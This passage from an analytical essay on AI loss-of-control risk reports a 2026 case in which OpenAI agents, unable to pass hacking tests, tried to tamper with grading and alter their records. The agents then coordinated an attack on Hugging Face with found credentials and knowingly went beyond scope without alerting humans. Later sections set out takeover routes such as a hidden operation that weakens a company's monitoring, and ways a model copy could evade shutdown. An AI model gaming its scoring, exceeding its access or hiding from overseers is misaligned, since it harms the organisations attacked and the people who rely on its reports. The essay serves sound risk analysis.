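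Within hours, the AI systems had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As METR understands it, submitting that flag would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw.

The agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. They tried to substitute easier programs, interfere with the grading and alter the records of their work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others joined experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so the rest could learn how the grading worked.

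The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next day it found a way to get files from the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

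METR used AI to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning as they joined. Most expressed more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
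| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and finding solutions or records in about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Many agents planned ways around automated security checks.

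METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people, such as innocuous descriptions on malicious files. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. One agent refused to join the attack, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR reports no attempts to threaten anyone or gain political power.

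Some of the questions most relevant to the agents' motives remain open. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI says agents continued to compromise its systems after that date. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not question. Much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and METR could not rule out that this model had given a misleading picture.

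### Other incidents

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report covering 122 runs of its own cyber tests. In Toronto, Christiano cited an example from the institute in which a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

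In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models may have mistaken the organisations for part of the tests, so these breaches are weaker evidence about motive than the attack on Hugging Face.

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute show that the problem affects more than one company's models. But all three happened in hacking tests, where the models were assigned to break into things, so they give little indication of how often an agent that handles invoices would do anything similar.

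### How close this was to a takeover attempt

Christiano sees the July incident as most of a takeover attempt, without the hostility to people or the ambition to rule. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives a similar personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months before the incident, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover.

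Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled both the company and the development of its future systems. She expects agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months. She acknowledges that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan.

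A commenter on her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This fits the July evidence well, but it is hardly reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts the same behavior. About two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample wanted infrastructure or credentials, which they could want without any wish to rule.

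Still, seeking a score in a test is very different from wanting to rule. The July agents needed the grading to go their way only once before their runs ended, so nothing they wanted required people to stay powerless afterwards. Cotra's "50%" compares the incident with earlier cheating and does not measure how likely the remaining steps are, namely treating people as opponents and wanting lasting control. Those steps may be much less likely to arise by accident than larger and better-organised cheating.

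The incident is therefore strong evidence for part of the reward argument, because agents that could not pass honestly went to great lengths to control the measurement. Agents that had already secured their score and still worked to keep people from changing it would be evidence for the rest, but METR reports no such behaviour. BetaKit reports that in October Christiano described the harms so far as "very small-scale". He was concerned about what the same behaviour would look like in far more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

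### The October 2026 evidence review

A wider body of experiments bears on the same question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and five co-authors grade 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They apply three criteria:

- Construct validity: does the study measure the property it claims to measure?
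- Content validity: does it cover the whole of that property?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Three of the review's authors scored each study on each criterion as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient. A study's evidence counted as speculative if it had any "insufficient" score, weak if its scores were mostly cautionary, and strong if they were mostly reasonable. The review then judged the property plausible or implausible, depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. The review also considers how a stricter or more generous scorer might have changed the verdicts.

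| Property | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
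| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

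The reviewers' overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. No study scored well on external validity, and the only one to receive a "highly" rating found evidence against situational awareness. The evidence was weak even though the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

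The review has two large gaps on premise 4. It concentrates on what models can do, because research on what they are inclined to do is sparse. It also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the 2026 incidents.

Many of the experiments the review covers are contrived. In one, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into invented crises in which only a harmful act would preserve their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been playing a role or solving a puzzle. The review also cites Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who warn that research on scheming AI, like the ape-language studies of the 1970s, risks reading human-like reasoning into behaviour.

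The July incident answers this objection for reward hacking. The reviewers' key uncertainty was whether models would exploit their scoring under natural conditions, without experimenters drawing it out. In July, OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill, and the agents attacked the scoring anyway. The conclusion about situational awareness also looks out of date, since these agents read a paper about their own test and planned around the grader they expected.

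The objection is still a good one when applied to self-preservation. Some of the July agents knowingly ended their own runs to get information for the others, which an agent with a strong drive to keep running would not do. Instrumental convergence is consistent with this if the agents' goal was the success of the group. But if it is consistent with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, its proponents need to specify in advance which one they expect.

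### Goals that last, and methods that might remove them

The convergence argument applies only to systems with long-term goals, which current systems may not have. A chatbot's apparent aims often change with the next request. The July agents were more persistent. When the agent that started the message board was running low on budget, it passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task, which continued the work and directed others. A group of short-lived agents can therefore pursue an aim for longer than any one of them could alone.

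Companies will probably make agents more persistent, because customers want agents that can finish a month's work without losing track of it. But an agent that stopped when the work was done would have little use for permanent control. The danger would come from goals with no natural end, such as a company's instruction to keep increasing profit, or from training that taught a model to value future scores as well as the present one.

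Developers may also learn to prevent such goals in time. They have a strong commercial reason to try, since an agent that fakes its results is of little use to customers. The July incident gave them a detailed record of the failure before it had done irreversible harm. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help show where the behaviour came from.

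Developers have less commercial incentive to fix misbehaviour that customers never notice. Christiano regards the available fixes as promising but partial, and says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that is developing a theoretical alternative in case present methods fail completely. According to BetaKit, he puts the project's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Most alignment research does not depend on this project, but nobody has yet shown that any other method would work on systems much more capable than today's. If such systems arrive around 2030, developers have only a few years to find a method that works on them.

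## How people could hand control to AI without a takeover

People could lose control by giving it away, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave this route its name, explains how.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets do roughly what people want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than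 elections, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

AI that did most of the work would weaken all of these ties. Companies would pay less in wages. The state would raise more of its money from AI profits, so it would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. A government with a largely automated army would have little reason to fear that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

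Oil states are the closest historical test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments pay less attention to their people. Political scientists disagree about this. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

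Pensioners also don't fit the theory well. Few work and hardly any could fight, yet they do well in most rich democracies because they vote. But they also have working relatives, and workers expect to grow old, so pensioners are safer than a whole population that nobody needed would be. Dependence on people is probably one of several things that support democracy, so losing it would endanger democracy but not necessarily end it.

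### Why people might not stop

Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and have higher costs than a rival that does not, and investors will notice. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Companies and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon make worthless, so the number of people who could take the work back starts to fall before AI has fully taken it over. In some jobs, keeping a person in charge could even look reckless, as in Duvenaud's example of a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate when a machine would be safer.

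Many economists would object that comparative advantage will always leave people some work, because even a producer who is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but says that people may be too much trouble to employ, just as few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour. A stronger reply is that comparative advantage guarantees people only some wage, which could be less than the cost of food and housing.

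Culture could drift in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who believed in it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and Kulveit and colleagues offer little evidence on how large the effect would be.

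The losses could then reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend for money on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend profits on lobbying and advertising against any rule that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence policy and culture for decades.

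But doctors, courts and governments eventually turned against the tobacco companies, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. The influence that the economy, culture and the state have on one another can therefore help correct a failure as well as spread it. But this correction took half a century and depended on officials and voters who still had power of their own.

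Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI uses land and energy more profitably than they do. Only relative disempowerment is a serious possibility within ten years, and it would be enough for people to lose control.

### An army staff that has to choose

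In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Lillis and Cohen's sources, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

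Human review caught the AI's error, but it nearly failed. The officers who received the report didn't know they were relying on an AI's judgement, because the document looked like any other. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* also reports that the Pentagon is making AI available to roughly three million personnel, partly because it fears that China will make decisions faster. The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

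The obvious lesson is to check more carefully, and at present that is right. It may stop being right, at least by the usual measures, as AI improves. Let *e* be the share of AI reports that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong reports that a human reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct reports that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

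Suppose reviewers correct 80% of wrong reports and reject 1% of correct ones.

| Share of AI reports that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 reports without review | Errors per 1,000 reports with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | about 20 |
| 1.2% | 12 | about 12 |
| 0.5% | 5 | about 11 |

Once fewer than about 1.2% of the AI's reports are wrong, the reviewers do more harm than good. And if each check takes an hour, a commander with an enemy approaching may not want to wait for it.

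The Alan Turing Institute's September 2026 report says, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that "a critical threshold is reached" when keeping meaningful human authority means accepting slower decisions or lower measured performance. Efficiency is a reason to keep people involved until that point, after which competition gives institutions a reason to give up human authority. The institute lists loss of meaningful human control among five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

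Passing the threshold would not justify dropping the reviewers. The table weights every error equally, but one false report that starts a war matters more than hundreds of misidentified fishing boats. An AI system that behaves well until an important moment could also have a low error rate, and catching such systems is part of the reviewers' job.

The staff could therefore keep human review for the few decisions that involve force. If these make up one report in 100, checking them takes only ten hours for every 1,000 reports. Armies will probably try this compromise. But large decisions rest on many small ones, and an officer who carefully approves a boarding may still be relying on a cargo analysis that nobody has checked. The Turing Institute says that human control is meaningful only if decision-makers can reliably assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative.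 In the ship case, officials could still enforce an alternative, but they came close to acting on evidence they had not assessed.

### How quickly organisations are adopting AI

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). An earlier version of the question asked only about using AI to produce goods and services, and 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. If the recent rise follows that pattern, half of all firms will use AI by late 2029 and 90% by late 2035, although rounding in the 18% and 22% figures could shift the first date by more than a year.

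Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The Census figure is lower partly because the Census counts a five-person restaurant the same as a bank. But the share of companies in McKinsey's survey reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share would probably have risen if firms that delegated more to AI were already outcompeting firms that kept people in charge, so the survey gives little sign that this is happening yet.

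Both surveys measure use of AI rather than deference to it, so a firm counts as a user even if its only use is one employee asking a chatbot to tidy up emails. Deference begins when people routinely accept an AI's decisions without being able to judge them, and it becomes hard to reverse when nobody is left who could do the work another way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Those figures would be much better evidence of control than the number of firms that use AI.

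The fastest measured shift is at Anthropic, where the share of research that Claude "leads" rose to 26% within six months. That share comes closer to measuring deference than either survey does. Few organisations know as much about AI as Anthropic or have as much reason to rely on it, but a handover there would matter far more than one at a typical firm, because an AI company's decisions could shape every later system.

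### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that its economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last stage is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

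Electricity is the best precedent for people who expect AI to spread slowly. Paul David (1990) found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share did not reach half until around 1920. Factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

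Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the main reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker". It would use the same email, documents and software as other employees, so a firm could adopt it without rebuilding anything. The false intelligence report is a small example of this. The analyst fitted a chatbot into an existing procedure, and officials found out only shortly before the planned operation. But a remote worker also needs permissions, someone to answer for its mistakes and customers who will accept it, and these take time to arrange however capable the AI is.

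Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control because companies want them to. They think more and more human jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, and that AI people cannot control will make too many mistakes to be worth using. For example, California suspended the self-driving company Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

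This protection works best against AI that visibly fails. Gradual disempowerment would come from AI that works well, and a company would lose no customers by dropping human checks that had stopped improving its results. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how soon AI reaches the Turing Institute's threshold in important work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will in some of the areas that matter most, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations. This is some evidence against the second prediction but does not refute it, because giving to charity need not be against the giver's interests.

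### What might keep people in charge

Even a population that did no work might keep its legal authority. Wiblin put this objection to Duvenaud, saying that if people owned all the AI systems, they would receive the profits and be richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats had owned the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep at least a small share forever.

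His examples are better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed. British industry began to grow rapidly in the late eighteenth century, yet the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. If AI reduced its owners to figureheads at that pace, they would keep real power for the rest of this century. AI could change the economy much faster than steam did, but property law and the habits of courts and officials might change more slowly.

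Voters could also insist on human control. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise it and then find that competition leaves them no practical way to provide it. He says no one ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Switzerland held two related votes, in 1962 and 1963, in which voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons and then a right to decide the question themselves. Italians voted against civilian nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, and Italy went without it despite the cost. Voters can therefore turn down a useful technology, although doing without nuclear power probably costs a country less than doing without AI that does most of its work.

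Duvenaud also thinks that people without jobs would have the time, and the help from AI, to protest more effectively than ever. He expects governments to respond by restricting their freedoms. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, which is that people would lose power because they had become so good at using it. A government might instead give in to the protests, especially if it still needed some of the protesters to run its power stations.

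AI that truly served its users could also warn them how a new law would affect their influence and help them organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it may not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. And a government might not let citizens have AI that would help them protest effectively against it. This second reason assumes a government willing to restrict its citizens, so it is stronger for autocracies than for democracies, where people could get AI's help before any such restrictions existed.

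The last objection, from AI Impacts, is that superior software, such as a calculator, rarely disempowers the people who use it. The reply is that people still decide what a calculator calculates, and AI could take over that choice as well. People have already given software this kind of authority in a few places, even when it was unreliable. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, based on faulty figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Courts had to presume that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the accused had no access to the evidence they needed. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

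The Horizon case shows that an institution can defer to a machine for years even when the machine doesn't outperform people. People eventually stopped deferring to Horizon, but far too late for many of the victims. Once the evidence came out, a journalist or judge could understand what Horizon had done wrong, but it would be harder to correct a system whose reasoning no human could follow.

### Whether ten years is enough

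Kulveit and colleagues give no date, and Duvenaud's own pessimistic forecast runs to 2100. He thinks there could be a long, comfortable period in which people have lost much of their influence but nobody has reason to take more of it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts for a much shorter period, from late 2025 to late 2030. The experts estimated the likely harm from 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning and revising their answers. Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI, was not among the five, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%. Concentration of power was, which suggests that the experts worried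 more about people using AI to gain power than about people handing power to AI.

These figures give the chance of a catastrophe, not specifically of losing control. Saeri and colleagues' definition of catastrophe includes both $100 billion in losses, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. The published probabilities do not show which of these an expert had in mind. The panel's estimate of a 16.6% chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics if no further precautions are taken is more relevant to the mechanism. But that category covers developers and states racing to release AI, which is only part of the competition Kulveit and colleagues describe.

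People would lose control through delegation alone by 2036 only if AI passed the Turing Institute's threshold in most large institutions, those institutions stopped paying to keep people in charge, and people lost the means to take control back. The first two conditions could be met in some armies, banks and AI companies at present adoption rates. The third looks unlikely across a whole society, because people will probably still run most of the physical economy, and many who did the work before AI will still be alive and able to teach it to others. A complete handover therefore seems more likely after 2036 than before.

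Duvenaud doubts that the process will stay gradual. He thinks people will most likely hand over part of their control, perhaps including much of the military, and then lose the rest quickly to a coup or to misaligned AI. In that case, people could lose control within ten years without having delegated all of it. If an army's staff work and communications already ran on AI by 2034, a system trying to take control would have much of what it would otherwise need to seize.

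## Whether people could stop AI or take control back

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. That works for a program on one computer whose owner wants to stop it. To stop AI that many companies run and millions of customers use, people would have to notice the problem, agree to shut the systems down, do so on all the relevant computers, and accept the losses from doing without them.

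Premise 5 is that people would fail at one of these steps or finish too late. They succeed only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time left before the point of no return

and if they are willing to pay the price. Gibbs reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. If he is right, all three steps have to fit into a season. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long they take.

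### Noticing the problem

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case. The dates come from METR's investigation and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An OpenAI agent finds a way to leave messages for other agents |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
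| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

The victim noticed within two days, but OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents. The public waited more than six weeks for a full account.

Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations, the earliest dating from April. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and that OpenAI disclosed this only in late September. A company may know about a problem well before it tells anyone, but governments and other companies can't respond until they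 hear about it.

The July agents made little effort to hide, but human hackers who try to hide can go undetected for much longer. In March 2020, hackers whom the US government has linked to Russian intelligence began to spread malicious code through updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Nobody discovered the code until December, and by then the hackers had broken into several US government departments. If an AI system hid as well as they did, all the time in Christiano's scenario could pass before anyone began to discuss a response.

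People have some advantages that the victims of the SolarWinds attack lacked. Developers can read much of what their agents write, and can use other AI systems to search it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. Such evaluators might have noticed the July message board sooner, but only if they had looked at the right records among those of tens of thousands of agents.

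A gradual change is harder to notice because no single day looks alarming. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came out in November 2026, about a year after the speedup began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because it takes months of data to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

### Agreeing to act

A single company can decide quickly to pause training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) dates the incident behind OpenAI's September pause to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the summer's probing of government websites. If reporters can disagree about what prompted a pause when nobody is trying to mislead them, an AI system trying to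 spread confusion would find it easy to start.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could be enough for a wider agreement. They would be the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. But Irving said none of the company heads wants to go first.

Nuclear testing is a good precedent for a deal among a handful of leaders. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing without signing a treaty. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. An AI deal would be harder to verify, because distant instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training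 a new model or serving customers.

American companies also face a legal obstacle. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that an agreement among competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law requiring all of them to slow down would solve this, but legislation usually takes much longer than a few months.

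Some of the people involved may not want to keep control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and he disputes Axios' reporting. It isn't clear how many employees hold this view, but even a few in senior positions could slow a decision that must be made within days.

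### Acting on all the relevant computers

AI's dependence on physical infrastructure would help people stop it or take control back. The most capable models need specialised chips, and most of the computing power sits in data centres too large to hide. A grid operator could cut off their electricity, and suppliers could refuse to deliver more diesel for their backup generators. People also control the chip supply, so AI could not quickly replace lost computers.

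Small copies are a bigger problem. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers in the winter of 2008–09. Security companies soon blocked most of its communications, yet about 400,000 machines still carried it in 2015. A frontier model could not spread as easily, because it needs far more memory than a worm, which fits on any computer. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, needs about a terabyte, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few homes have that much hardware, but thousands of companies and universities do.

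One surviving copy on 13 chips would not put AI in control. It could do the work of a small team, and it would have to gain computers faster than people found the ones it was using. But nobody could be sure that a shutdown had worked, and a government that turned the data centres back on might let a surviving copy spread again.

Theft is worse, because a foreign government could run a stolen model in its own data centres, and switching off American ones would leave that copy running. In his interview with Patel, Christiano says there is a good chance that a very powerful system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen if a developer delayed its release for safety reasons. Mowshowitz says protecting a model from a state seems impossible once the model runs on three companies' clouds and a substantial share of the world's chips. Developers have already published the parameters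 of many weaker models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

Anthropic is trying to make theft harder. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those are substantial repairs, but they also suggest that even a company that takes the threat seriously had many weaknesses.

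Other AI systems could help search for copies. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. This is plausible as long as the defending systems are loyal and at least roughly as capable as the ones they are searching for.

### Bearing the cost

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines had failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but repairs took days because technicians had to fix many of the machines one at a time.

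Shutting down AI today would probably disrupt hospitals and airlines less than that, since most still have staff who can work without it. The disruption will grow as organisations dismiss those people or stop training them. Meanwhile, the evidence of danger may become clearer. Governments could therefore find that by the time most people believe a shutdown is necessary, it would be ruinous. Rivalry adds to the danger of a shutdown, since an army that switched off its AI during a war might lose. Christiano has pointed out more generally that people, companies and countries that don't use AI face risks if others do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

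Stopping the training of new models is much cheaper than switching off the ones in use. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27% of this went to running models for paid use. The other 73%, about $6.5 billion, paid for training, research, free users and other things. A company that trained less could save some of that money and keep selling its existing models, at least until a competitor offered something better. But stopping training works only before a dangerous system exists. Once one is in use, the company would have to switch off a product its customers are paying for.

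### What the pauses of 2026 tested

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's pause in August, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

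| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in its added safeguards |
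| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

This record is good evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it did not know whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, so the company was willing to act before something went wrong.

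The pauses were also narrow. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and that Amodei expects this research to make up for part of the lost time. Both companies kept developing and selling models. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace, and two more models on 9 November. METR's assessment of Anthropic's faster progress covered much of the same period.

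Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders can know whether the November delay happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. But it notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real. It is less certain that the delay will end for good reasons, because Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

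The largest gap in this record is that no AI system tried to keep the work going. In every case, the company owned the computers and its staff could still give orders. Stopping a training run under those conditions shows that a company is willing to stop, but gives little evidence about whether it could stop a system that resisted. None of these pauses required customers to give up a service they relied on, or required a second company or a foreign government to pause as well.

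### Attempts to slow everyone down

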